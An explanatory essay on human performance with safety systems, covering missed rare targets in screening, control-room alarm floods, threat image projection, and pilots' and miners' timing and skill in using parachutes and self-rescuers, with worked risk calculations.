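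Researchers have also disagreed for decades about what declines, as *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes. Many studies from the 1960s and 1970s found that sensitivity stayed constant while people became more reluctant to report a signal, so hits and false alarms fell together. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity usually fell too. Newer work has challenged that conclusion, partly because participants in most vigilance experiments make so few false alarms that d′, the measure of sensitivity, is hard to estimate.

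Klein and Feltmate also consider the possibility that people sometimes stop watching. Someone who looks away or daydreams for a minute reports no signals during that time, real or imagined. Averaged over a session, these lapses can look like a higher threshold for reporting signals combined with lower sensitivity. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because breaks and changes of task can prevent lapses, but asking a daydreaming operator to report doubtful signals more readily will do little.

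How long a signal lasts also affects whether an operator notices it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when signals stay visible rather than appearing briefly. This is a good reason to keep an alarm light on until the fault has gone, so that an operator who looks away for a minute can still see it.

### Rare targets

People miss a large share of the targets in baggage images and mammograms when targets are rare, even though the images stay on the screen until the viewer moves on, so a momentary lapse should matter less. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task. Volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

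Part of this increase may be a sensible adjustment. The threshold that gives the lowest expected cost is:

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

where β is the ratio of harmless to dangerous events, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. Take a viewer with a d′ of 3 who considers both errors equally bad. With targets in half the images, the best threshold gives a miss rate of 7%. With targets in 1% of images, the best threshold is so much higher that the viewer misses 51%. A viewer who considers a miss five times as bad as a false alarm would miss 31%, close to what Wolfe and colleagues observed. This doesn't show that the volunteers made such a calculation. But it does show that a person can make the fewest possible errors overall and still miss half the targets. For bombs and tumours, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the threshold should rise far less.

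A higher threshold is only part of the explanation. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They can also get so used to answering "no target" that they press the key before they mean to. In one experiment, volunteers who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. An "undo" button would help with such slips, but not with a weapon the screener never looked at.

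Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later viewed the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, and they missed 12%. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap, but radiologists in the second session also knew they were taking part in a test.

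Airport screeners are also prone to missing rare targets, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but gives no comparison rate for when weapons were common, so the figure does not show how much of the miss rate was due to rarity.

A particular kind of target can be much rarer than targets in general. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in baggage. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not trained screeners, and some of the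 rare items may have been harder to see. Still, the result suggests that operators with a good overall detection rate can be very poor at detecting unusual threats.

The effect is difficult to remove. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. It added short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned afterward whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they worked at least partly by lowering people's threshold for reporting a target.

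### Alarm floods

Control-room operators can have the opposite problem of getting more warnings than they can read. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, several hours after a lightning storm had disrupted the plant. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Before the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes an excessive number of alarms and screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff had also kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have made the situation easier to understand, but the operators would still have had a false valve reading.

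Five years later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published the first edition of its alarm guide, EEMUA 191. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines the guide's limits with those in later American and international standards. The limits apply to each operator console in a large plant with a central control room.

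| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms per ten minutes in normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes during an upset | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

The limit on the average alarm rate is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven the rate was about 250 alarms per ten minutes, 25 times the level that now defines a flood.

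The guidance also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If designers give most alarms high priority, operators cannot quickly pick out the urgent ones.

These limits are not binding in themselves, because EEMUA 191 contains no mandatory requirements, unlike the international standard, according to IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021). The limits are also hard to meet. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of the 37 operator consoles it examined met the limit for normal running, and about another quarter received one to two alarms per ten minutes. The limit for major upsets was harder to meet, although upsets are when operators most need their alarms and when any credit a risk calculation gives to their response matters most.

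If alarms are frequent in normal running, operators can learn to ignore them before an emergency begins. On 25 September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and injured eight. HPOG's *Alarm handling* reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. That is two to three per ten minutes, which is in the "poor" range even without an alarm flood. During one incident, the plant produced 8,500 alarms, at about 12 a minute.

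Plants can reduce the number of alarms by removing those that require no action and by repairing faulty sensors that trigger the same alarm repeatedly. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends starting with the alarms that sound most often, since a few alarms usually account for much of the total. Reviewing every alarm takes far more work, but it may be necessary if priorities are wrong throughout the system.

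### Threat image projection

Airports have too few real threats to keep screeners in practice or to measure how many they miss. Threat image projection (TIP) software supplies artificial ones by inserting a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the software displays a message that the image was fictitious. If the screener passes the bag, it displays a message that they missed the threat. The software records hits and misses.

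Threat image projection (TIP) makes targets more common without putting weapons on aircraft. Suppose it inserts a fictitious threat into the X-ray image of one bag in 50, and a screener views 2,000 bags a week. TIP would then show the screener 200 fictitious threats in five weeks. If the screener misses 40 of them, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 26%. An airport could wait years for enough real weapons to make the same estimate, and it would not learn about most of the weapons its screeners missed.

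Laboratory experiments support the basic idea. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, volunteers searched for a letter T among Ls. They missed fewer of the rare targets when the experimenters added extra searches with known targets and gave feedback after each. When there were two rare targets, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared in the extra searches. Airport screeners may likewise become good at finding the weapons in the TIP library but improve little at finding new or unusual ones. Airports can add new images regularly, but only of threats that someone has already thought of.

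A screener can raise the TIP detection rate by stopping more bags, without getting better at recognising weapons. Managers can detect this by also recording how many harmless bags each screener stops, which lets them estimate sensitivity and threshold separately. Inserted pictures may also look slightly different from real objects, and if screeners learn to recognise the difference, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons.

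It is also unclear whether inserting targets is the best use of an organisation's effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screeners detected no more cancers with inserted test cases than with double screening, in which two people examine each image. That result comes from mammograms rather than baggage, and inserted cases may still help a viewer who works alone. But a second viewer can catch a real target that the first one missed, whereas a TIP image only tests whether the first viewer was paying attention.

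## Whether the operator acts in time

A person can see a danger clearly and still not use the safeguard against it. In June 2025 the pilot of a small Cirrus aircraft over Tennessee told air traffic controllers that her engine had lost oil pressure, and they suggested airports where she might land. A flight instructor in another aircraft overheard and reminded her that a Cirrus carries a parachute for the whole aircraft. She deployed it and came down in trees, apparently unhurt. The Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association includes the case in *CAPS Event #177* (2026), its running list of deployments. The pilot had noticed the fault at once, but she still had to decide to use the parachute while the aircraft was high enough for it to open.

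### When activating is worth the cost

An operator should activate a safeguard when:

p × L > C

Suppose p is the chance of disaster if the operator does nothing, L is the loss that activating the mechanism would avoid, and C is the cost of activating it. The operator should act once pL exceeds C, or equivalently, once p exceeds C/L.

For an aircraft parachute this threshold is low. In 2019 a fully equipped new Cirrus SR20 cost about $560,000, according to AVweb's *Did The Parachute Beget Cirrus Hate?*. If deploying the parachute always destroys the aircraft, and a pilot with one passenger values avoiding both deaths at $20 million, C/L is 0.028. The pilot should then deploy the parachute if doing so removes a 3% chance of a fatal crash, even though 97 of 100 such deployments would prove unnecessary.

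People misjudge the terms of this rule in several ways. When activation damages equipment, they tend to overstate C. An aircraft that is about to crash is lost with or without the parachute, so its price counts against the parachute only if the pilot would have landed safely. Activation also doesn't always destroy the aircraft. AVweb's *Aviation Consumer*, a summary of a 2012 safety review, reports that owners repaired at least 12 aircraft that had landed under a parachute and flew them again.

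Activating a mechanism that uses up a limited resource, such as the oxygen in a breathing set, increases the risk of having none later. That increase is hard to estimate because it depends on how long the emergency will last.

Activation can also mean giving up control. A Cirrus pilot cannot steer under the parachute, and *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident* (Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson, 2017) mentions anecdotes of pilots who oppose the device for that reason. Pilots who trust their own skill will underestimate p, and they may do so just after their own mistake has caused the emergency. In the accidents studied, pilots deployed the parachute in 46% of those with a cause unrelated to the pilot, but in only 14% of the rest. Part of this gap arises because many pilot errors happen during landing, when the aircraft is too low for a parachute.

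Blame distorts the operator's decision because everyone can see the cost of activating a safety mechanism, but nobody can prove that a disaster would have followed otherwise. In the earlier example, one alarm in 106 is real. If a shutdown costs less than 1/106 of the loss from an explosion, an operator with no better information should shut the plant down at every alarm, and will be responsible for an average of 105 needless shutdowns for each useful one. A manager who reprimands operators for needless shutdowns raises C for them personally, so they will wait longer than the company should want.

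An operator can often wait and learn more before deciding whether to act, but the rule doesn't account for this. Suppose that the Cirrus pilot in the example has an even chance of restarting the engine in the next minute, and can still use the parachute afterwards unless the aircraft has sunk too low. With C/L at 0.028, waiting is better only if it has less than about a 1.4% chance of ending in a fatal crash.

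### The Cirrus parachute

Cirrus fits the Cirrus Airframe Parachute System (CAPS) as standard on its SR20 and SR22 aircraft. The pilot pulls a red handle, a rocket draws out the parachute, and the aircraft comes down under it at about 17 knots. The company compares the impact to a drop of 10 feet. *How Cirrus radically reduced fatal accidents*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives a maximum deployment speed of 133 to 140 knots, depending on the model, and a minimum height of 400 feet in level flight or 920 feet in a spin.

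A pilot first landed safely under the parachute in October 2002, after a badly installed aileron jammed. Many other pilots crashed without trying it. Flying magazine reported that Cirrus's chief executive, Alan Klapmeier, wrote to every owner in November 2006 after a run of fatal accidents in bad weather.

The 2012 review in *Aviation Consumer* magazine put the fatal accident rate for the two models at 1.6 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.2 for general aviation, which is roughly all flying outside the airlines and the military. The Cessna Corvalis, which is built and performs much like the SR22 but has no parachute, had a rate of 1.0. Yet the parachute generally worked when pilots used it within its limits. It had been deployed 31 times, with 57 people on board in total. Of these, 39 were unhurt and 6 died, several of them after deployments at very low height or excessive speed.

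COPA had identified about 83 other pilots who never used the parachute in emergencies where it should have worked. Together with the 31 deployments, this suggests that pilots used the parachute in only 27% of the recorded cases. The figure is rough, because COPA judged the 83 cases with hindsight and nobody counted the pilots who got out of trouble without using the parachute. Rick Beach, COPA's accident specialist, compared the pilots' reluctance to that of early jet crews, many of whom died without using their new ejection seats.

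Beach had been urging owners to "pull early, pull often". The company acted after 2011, when 16 fatal accidents occurred worldwide, five of them within two weeks. Its new training differed from the old in what pilots practised and in how other pilots judged them afterwards:

- In the simulator, pilots physically pulled a handle instead of saying that they would.
- Before takeoff they reminded themselves when the parachute would become usable, and at about 500 feet they called out "flaps and CAPS".
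- Instructors taught them to consider the parachute throughout an emergency and, if they decided against it, to think "not yet" rather than "no".
- COPA and Cirrus encouraged owners to applaud a pilot who had used the parachute instead of second-guessing the decision.

AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends* (October 2014) describes an instructor who followed the "not yet" approach, keeping the parachute in reserve while she gathered information. After an engine failure, she took the controls and set up an ordinary emergency landing. She did not like how the landing was going, so she deployed the parachute before the aircraft was too low for it to work.

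### Deployments and accident rates over time

COPA lists 5 deployments in 2011, 7 in 2012, 10 in 2013 and 12 in 2014. The fatal accident rate fell over the same years. The figures below come from organisations that did not all count in the same way.

| Period | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.6 | Cirrus |
| 2012 review | 1.6 | *Aviation Consumer* |
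| 2013 | 1.01 | Cirrus |
| 12 months to October 2014 | 0.32 | COPA |
| Three years to the end of 2017 | 0.78 | COPA |
| 2018 | 0.6 | *Aviation Consumer* |

The two Cirrus figures come from AVweb's *Cirrus Reports Dramatic Accident Reduction*. The 2018 figure comes from AVweb's *Cirrus At 25* and is based on an assumed million hours flown by the fleet that year.

The fatal accident rate roughly halved, from 1.6 to 0.78 per 100,000 hours. COPA's *Cirrus Accident Statistics* bases the 0.78 on 21 fatal accidents in about 2.7 million hours, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.2. A rate of 1.6 lies well outside that range, so the improvement is real. People often cite a fivefold drop, using an earlier figure of 0.32, but that figure is less reliable because it covers a single year with about three fatal accidents. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.9.

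No comparable rate exists for recent years. Durden (2025), in *Cirrus Safety*, counted six fatal SR22 accidents worldwide in 2024 and none in the SR20, in a fleet of more than 10,000 aircraft. Cirrus declined to tell Durden how many hours the fleet flew.

COPA also numbers the fatal accidents, and its count rose from 170 in April 2023 to 194 in February 2026, or about 8.5 a year. If each aircraft still flies about 170 hours a year, as in 2014, the current fatal accident rate is around 0.5 per 100,000 hours. GAJSC (2026), a US general aviation safety committee, estimates 0.52 for American general aviation as a whole in the fiscal year to late August. By this rough calculation, Cirrus aircraft are now about as safe as the average, which has also improved.

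By 25 August 2026, COPA's list of parachute deployments had 178 entries, 151 of which COPA counts as "saves". In 16 others the pilot deployed the parachute too low, and in 2 at too high a speed. Late decisions therefore still account for most of the deployments that did not work as intended. By November, COPA (2026) had counted 153 saves and 309 survivors.

### What happened to pilots who did not deploy it

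Alaziz and colleagues made the most careful comparison of accidents in which pilots did and did not use the parachute. They collected US National Transportation Safety Board reports on 268 Cirrus accidents and incidents between 2001 and 2016. Pilots deliberately deployed the parachute in 57 of them, and 8 of those (14.0%) were fatal. The other 211 included 82 fatal accidents (38.9%).

The raw comparison is biased against the parachute because many of the accidents without a deployment happened on or near a runway, where few people die. Excluding accidents during taxiing, takeoff and landing roughly corrects for this. By the published counts, about 64% of the remaining accidents without a deployment were fatal, compared with about 14% of those with one.

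The researchers adjusted for more factors, including weather, phase of flight, cause, distance from an airport and the pilot's age. They used logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. The odds of a fatal accident were 13.1 times as high when the pilot did not deploy the parachute (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 38.3). They were 5.3 times as high in weather that required flying by instruments. Cirrus recommended using the parachute in such weather, but pilots were not significantly more likely to use it then.

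The researchers estimated that an accident was about three times as likely to be fatal when the parachute was not deployed (adjusted relative risk 2.99, interval 1.5 to 5.8). The odds ratio was much higher, at 13, because odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it does not happen. When an outcome is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of probabilities. Not deploying the parachute added about 25 percentage points to the chance that an accident was fatal.

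Even the lower estimate may be too favourable to the parachute. A pilot who loses power and glides to a safe landing may have no reportable accident, so the case is left out of the data. If the pilot had deployed the parachute instead, the case would have been counted, because the researchers included incidents in which the parachute caused the only damage. The comparison therefore omits many safe landings made without a parachute. The size of this bias is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between 64% and 14%.

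In six of the eight fatal accidents in which the parachute was deployed, the aircraft seems to have been too low, and in a seventh it was too fast. In the eighth, the aircraft caught fire after a mid-air collision. Cirrus told AOPA that nobody had died after a deployment within the normal limits, which fits most of this record. A crash near Manchester in February 2026 may be an exception. Two people died after deploying the parachute close to power lines, and investigators have not yet established why they used it.

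### How much of the improvement came from training

Fatal accidents fell from 16 in 2011 to 3 in 2014, while the saves on COPA's list rose from 3 to 12. If all nine additional saves would otherwise have been fatal accidents, they would account for nine of the drop of 13. Some of those pilots would probably have landed safely without the parachute, so it probably accounts for fewer than nine. But the fleet was growing, so fatal accidents might have risen if nothing had changed.

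The year 2011 is also a poor starting point. Cirrus acted because that year was exceptionally bad, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one whatever anyone does. Using the 2012 review's rate of 1.6 avoids some of this problem, but general aviation also became safer. Its fatal accident rate fell from 1.2 to 0.98 on one count and to 0.80 on another. If Cirrus had only matched that improvement, its rate would have fallen from 1.6 to between 1.1 and 1.3. It actually fell to 0.78, so the general trend could explain between a third and two-thirds of the fall.

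The share of accidents that were fatal is better evidence for the parachute. *Cirrus At 25* reports that this share fell significantly for both models after 2012, while it stayed fairly stable for other aircraft. In 2018, the SR22 had a record 20 accidents in the United States, but only 4 were fatal. We would expect this if pilots still got into trouble but more of them used the parachute. However, an increase in minor landing accidents, which are common in Cirrus aircraft, would also lower the share.

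Alaziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the years after the training changed. From 2014 to 2016, pilots used the parachute in 40% to 42% of accidents, and between 12% and 26% of accidents were fatal. The researchers wanted more evidence before crediting the training. Pilots who deployed the parachute had more experience in a Cirrus, with a median of 350 hours against 158, but no more total flying experience. Familiarity with the aircraft may make the decision to deploy it easier.

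Cirrus changed much else about its training at the same time. Pilots spent more time in simulators, practised emergencies under heavy workload and could get advice from experienced mentors. Travis Klumb of Cirrus also attributed the high early accident rate partly to pilots' unfamiliarity with a new type of aircraft. The training changes and pilots' growing familiarity with the aircraft could each have prevented accidents without anyone using the parachute. COPA's members crash less often than other owners, but people who join a safety-minded association may already have been more careful.

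Parachute training probably saved many lives, but the records do not show that it caused all of the improvement. Its benefits also depend on whether it reaches new pilots. Cirrus introduced free training for buyers of used aircraft after total accidents began to rise, because some of these buyers hired instructors who did not know that type of aircraft.

### Saving oxygen at the Sago mine

Deploying the parachute on a Cirrus means giving up the aircraft to save a life. A miner who puts on a breathing set may be using oxygen they will need to survive an hour later.

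On 2 January 2006 an explosion filled the Sago coal mine in West Virginia with smoke and carbon monoxide. One crew of thirteen got out alive, but a crew of twelve was trapped deeper in the mine. Only six of the thirteen who escaped put on their self-rescuers, which supply an hour of oxygen. One miner explained that he was saving his oxygen.

This was a choice between two risks to the same life, so L is the same for both and drops out of the rule. The miner should use the oxygen during whichever hour it would most reduce the chance of death. Saving it has no benefit if the way out takes thirty minutes, but waiting could be right if the way out takes three hours and the worst smoke lies ahead.

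However, the miner has little information for making this choice. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so someone without a gas detector can't tell how dangerous the air is. It also impairs judgement before it kills, so a person who waits for clear signs of poisoning may no longer be able to put on the set. Putting the set on at once is usually the safer rule, because using it too early wastes some oxygen, while waiting too long may be an irreversible mistake. Spare sets make this rule easier to follow because a miner who uses the first one too early still has others. By 2012 American miners had access to several each, according to the Department of Labor.

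The trapped crew did try to use its sets. Randal McCloy, the only survivor of the twelve, told investigators that the foreman ordered everyone to put them on, but that four, including the foreman's, would not work. The Los Angeles Times' *Sago Survivor Recalls Miners' Last Hours* reports that McCloy tried all four and one seemed to have a broken valve. The men shared the remaining sets and sheltered behind a cloth curtain. After about an hour and a half, two went to look for a way out and came back choking.

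International Coal News reported that federal investigators concluded the sets were in working order. Later tests of this model, the SR-100, found that about 1% of units lacked enough starting oxygen. If each of the twelve sets had an independent 1% chance of this fault, the chance of four or more failures would have been about 1 in 200,000. This fault is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the crew's sets had been damaged in the same way. But a set that works on a test bench may still have been no help to its user in the mine, because the user did not start it correctly or mistook a slow start for a failure. The evidence does not show which of these happened.

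Investigators also found that the miners had not used up any of the sets. Between 28% and 79% of the air supply remained, according to testimony described by International Coal News. Fox News (2015) reports that a federal official told the families nobody knew why. The men may have been saving oxygen, or they may have thought the air behind the curtain was good enough. They also expected a quick rescue, and people who expect help within an hour or two have a reason to stay put and ration what they have. McCloy believed that a seismograph on the surface would detect their banging on the roof bolts, but officials had not brought one to the mine because they were fairly sure where the men were.

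### Time margin

The time margin is the time available before harm minus the time the operator needs to respond. If it is negative, the safeguard fails even if the operator does everything right.

Response time has four parts: detecting the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose an engine stops 2,000 feet above the ground and the aircraft sinks at 1,000 feet a minute. The pilot has 90 seconds before reaching 500 feet, the height at which Cirrus pilots learn to treat the parachute as available after takeoff. The times below are invented for illustration.

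| Stage | Pilot who decides on the spot | Pilot who decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Diagnosis, including an attempt to restart | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Decision | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Action | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 90 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time margin | 0 seconds | 35 seconds |

Both pilots pull the parachute handle equally fast, and the whole difference comes from deciding beforehand what would justify pulling it, which pilots can do in a takeoff briefing. In April 2026 an SR22 lost all engine power soon after leaving Santa Fe, New Mexico. The instructor on board took control, levelled the wings and deployed the parachute at about 500 feet. The aircraft came down among houses, and neither person on board was hurt.

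Real response times vary, so engineers estimate the chance that a response takes longer than the time available. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution. It allows no negative times and includes a few people who take much longer than the rest. The chance of being too late is:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ)

where t is the time available, m is the median response time, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ has the same meaning as in the formula for miss rates.

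If the median response time is 4 minutes and σ is 0.8, an operator with 10 minutes available has a 13% chance of acting too late, because ln(10/4)/0.8 is about 1.15. The table also shows this chance if the median falls to 2 minutes, or if responses become more consistent and σ falls to 0.4.

| Time available | Median 4 minutes, σ 0.8 | Median 2 minutes, σ 0.8 | Median 4 minutes, σ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
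| 5 minutes | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| 10 minutes | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| 20 minutes | 2% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

Comparing averages would hide most of this risk. The median operator in the first column needs 4 minutes and has 5, yet nearly two in five responses come too late. Halving the median response time has the same effect as doubling the time available. When time is very short, speeding everyone up helps most, but with 10 minutes or more, helping the slowest responders works better.

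The calculation covers only people who eventually act. If 5% of operators would never activate the safeguard, the failure rate with 20 minutes available rises from 2% to about 7%, and extra time cannot bring it below 5%. At least some of the 83 Cirrus pilots who never used their parachutes belong in this group. An engineer who fits a curve to recorded response times will miss these people because they have no response times.

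### Minimum-time rules and how to check them

Chemical plants often count an operator's response to an alarm as a protection layer that fails on no more than one demand in ten. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, sets out rules for when this is reasonable. The process safety time is the time available before the harm can no longer be prevented. The maximum allowable response time is the part of it in which the operator must diagnose the problem, correct it and get out of danger. Bridges recommends that:

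- the allowable response time be no more than half of the process safety time;
- it be more than 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant;
- it be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room.

A plant that follows these rules for a task outdoors therefore needs at least 20 minutes between the alarm and the harm. With the assumed response times above, 13% of operators would take longer than their allotted 10 minutes, but only 2% would take longer than 20. The remaining 10 minutes are a reserve, but the operator may not be able to use all of it because a tank can keep filling for a while after someone starts to close a valve.

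The minimums are rules of thumb and do not guarantee a failure rate below one in ten. The same assumed operators would fail about one time in ten if given about 11 minutes, and about one time in a hundred if given about 26. They would need more time to match those rates if the diagnosis were harder or the walk longer. Engineers can give operators more time by setting the alarm further from the danger point, but this causes more false alarms.

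A plant can check that operators have enough time by running timed walk-throughs. A supervisor simulates the alarm and starts a clock. The operator works out what is wrong, walks to the right valve, goes through the motions of closing it and leaves the area. This can reveal obstacles that a calculation misses, such as a valve that nobody can turn without a wrench. Bridges suggests that a plant may need one walk-through per operator per alarm each year. Operators often have no time to look up a procedure, so they have to be able to respond from memory.

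A plant needs 29 drills without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in ten. With ten operators, it would need about three years to collect that many for one alarm. Bridges allows plants to switch to expert judgement after the first year or two, but ranks expert judgement as the least robust of four ways to validate a failure rate and site data as the most robust. A small plant that switches early may never have enough drills to support the failure rate it uses.

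Drills also measure some parts of the response better than others. They time the walk to the valve fairly accurately, but they are much less informative about detection, because the operator usually knows that a drill is under way. They barely test the decision, because a simulated shutdown loses no production and nobody has to justify it to a manager. C in the decision rule is therefore close to zero, so an operator who responds in four minutes during a drill may hesitate for much longer when the shutdown is real.

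## Whether the equipment is used correctly

A miner who decides in time to use a self-rescuer still has to put it on correctly, perhaps while kneeling in smoke with only a cap lamp for light. In 1985 the US Bureau of Mines and the University of Kentucky began testing how many people could do this. Vaught, Brnich and colleagues (1993) summarise the results in *An Overview of Research on Self-Contained Self-Rescuer Training*.

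### What the wearer has to do

A self-rescuer supplies oxygen through a mouthpiece and absorbs the carbon dioxide that the wearer breathes out. It protects the wearer only if no other air gets in. Three steps isolate the lungs, and the Bureau called them critical:

1. Start the oxygen. Without it, the wearer rebreathes the same air and may lose consciousness.
2. Insert the mouthpiece and seal the lips around it.
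3. Put on the noseclips, so that no smoke or gas enters through the nose.

Putting on goggles, tightening the straps and replacing the miner's cap are secondary steps that prepare the wearer to travel. Skipping them is not immediately fatal, but a loose neck strap can let the set pull the mouthpiece out. The Bureau therefore counted people as proficient only if they isolated their lungs and also secured the set well enough to escape.

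Mine rescue teams, who wore a different kind of breathing apparatus, took a 20-hour initial course and then practised wearing their apparatus for at least two hours every two months. After self-rescuers came into American mines in 1981, ordinary miners usually got a film or a demonstration once a year, as a small part of an eight-hour refresher class, and few ever put a self-rescuer on.

### From fourteen steps to six

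In the first trial, at a Kentucky coal company, 50 people each tried to put on a self-rescuer while researchers filmed them. Fourteen were surface workers with no training on the device. Twenty were miners who had practised with it in 1981 and had last seen a demonstration seven months earlier. The other sixteen had similar experience but saw a demonstration just before the trial.

None of the trained miners was proficient at putting on a self-contained self-rescuer, and a third did not isolate their lungs. *Effect of Training Strategy on Self-Contained Self-Rescuer Donning Performance*, by Vaught, Brnich and Kellner, reports a slightly higher failure rate of 39%, with 22 of 36 miners succeeding. About half of those who succeeded took more than a minute.

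The films showed miners interrupting one step to start another and finishing neither. They spent most of their time adjusting straps and looking for goggles they had dropped. The official procedure encouraged this by putting strap adjustment before some critical steps. Putting on the noseclips could be the tenth of 14 or more steps. The procedure's pictures showed a person standing in a well-lit room, but miners can't stand up in a low coal seam.

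The researchers then designed a procedure called "3+3". The miner kneels, puts the set on the floor, lays the cap down so that its lamp lights the set, and puts the neck strap loosely over the head. The three critical steps follow, then the three secondary ones. Some steps involve several movements, such as releasing a lever and pulling off a lid to start the oxygen, but the miner has to remember only six steps in order. This order worked for every model then in use.

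The Bureau tested 3+3 in workshops for people from the Kentucky coal industry. Just after watching a short video, 172 of 179 trainees (96%) completed the critical steps, and 46% performed the whole sequence perfectly on the first try. The two trials involved different people, so the comparison is not exact. Recent instruction probably does not explain the whole improvement, because sixteen of the miners in the first trial had also just seen a demonstration. Kovac and Vaught, in *Self-Contained Self-Rescuers*, report that the new method also halved the time needed.

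A simpler procedure mainly keeps people from skipping steps or doing them in the wrong order. It helps less with steps that are physically awkward. Three months after learning the 3+3 procedure, only one of 72 people made an error with the noseclips, but about a third made one with the straps and 15% did not start the oxygen properly. Reducing those errors further probably requires changing the equipment, for example by using a strap that needs no adjustment.

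### Forgetting within ninety days

In July 1986, 155 technical and professional staff at the Bureau's Pittsburgh research centre repeated the 3+3 sequence until each performed it perfectly within 90 seconds. None had practised with a self-rescuer before. About 90 days later, the researchers retested 72 of them. The table combines the counts in the two Bureau publications.

| Performance after 90 days | People | Share |
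|---|---|---|
| Perfect sequence | 13 | 18% |
| Imperfect, but good enough to escape | 12 | 17% |
| Lungs isolated, but set not secured well enough to escape | 33 | 46% |
| Lungs not isolated | 14 | 19% |

The probability of correct use after three months was therefore 81% if the wearer only needed protection from the air, and 35% if the wearer also had to travel through the mine. Even by the easier standard, 19% of wearers would use the set incorrectly, while later testing found starting oxygen missing in about 1% of SR-100s. The test also took place without smoke or danger.

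Half of the 72 people had a refresher 30 days before the retest. Depending on how they had first learned, they watched a demonstration, worked through a shortened computer lesson or marked the steps on paper, but none handled the set. The refresher made no measurable difference. Seven of the 36 people in each group failed to isolate their lungs.

Skills declined most with the SR-100. Researchers trained 169 miners to use it and retested 77 of them about 90 days later. About 90% were not proficient, although all had originally performed perfectly. The SR-100 was small enough to wear on a belt, so miners could keep it within reach, but its small size did not necessarily make it easier to use.

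Changing models can cause errors too. In an experiment with 41 workers who had trained every year on an older Draeger set, those who practised on the Draeger and then tried the SR-100 did worse than a control group that used the Draeger after a year without practice. The groups were small, and the SR-100 may have been harder to put on. But a mine that buys a new model cannot assume its miners' old skills will carry over.

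### Errors that training taught

In early 1989 the Bureau tested how well 243 miners at eight mines in the eastern United States could put on self-contained self-rescuers. All had received training and had some opportunity to practise. Between 10% and 63% of the miners at each mine were proficient, although the abstract of the original report, *Self-Contained Self-Rescuer Donning Proficiency at Eight Eastern Underground Coal Mines* (Vaught, Wiehagen and Brnich, 1991), gives the lowest figure as 13%. Between 3% and 40% failed to isolate their lungs from the surrounding air. The mine with the highest proficiency had trained everyone only a week earlier.

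Some of the errors came from the training. Instructors often let miners stop before inserting the mouthpiece, explain how they would do it, and go on to the next step. Regulations allowed this, and it avoided having to disinfect mouthpieces. In effect, miners practised going straight from the oxygen to the noseclips. At one mine, 44% of those who completed both the mouthpiece and noseclip steps put the noseclips on first, an awkward order that no training material recommended.

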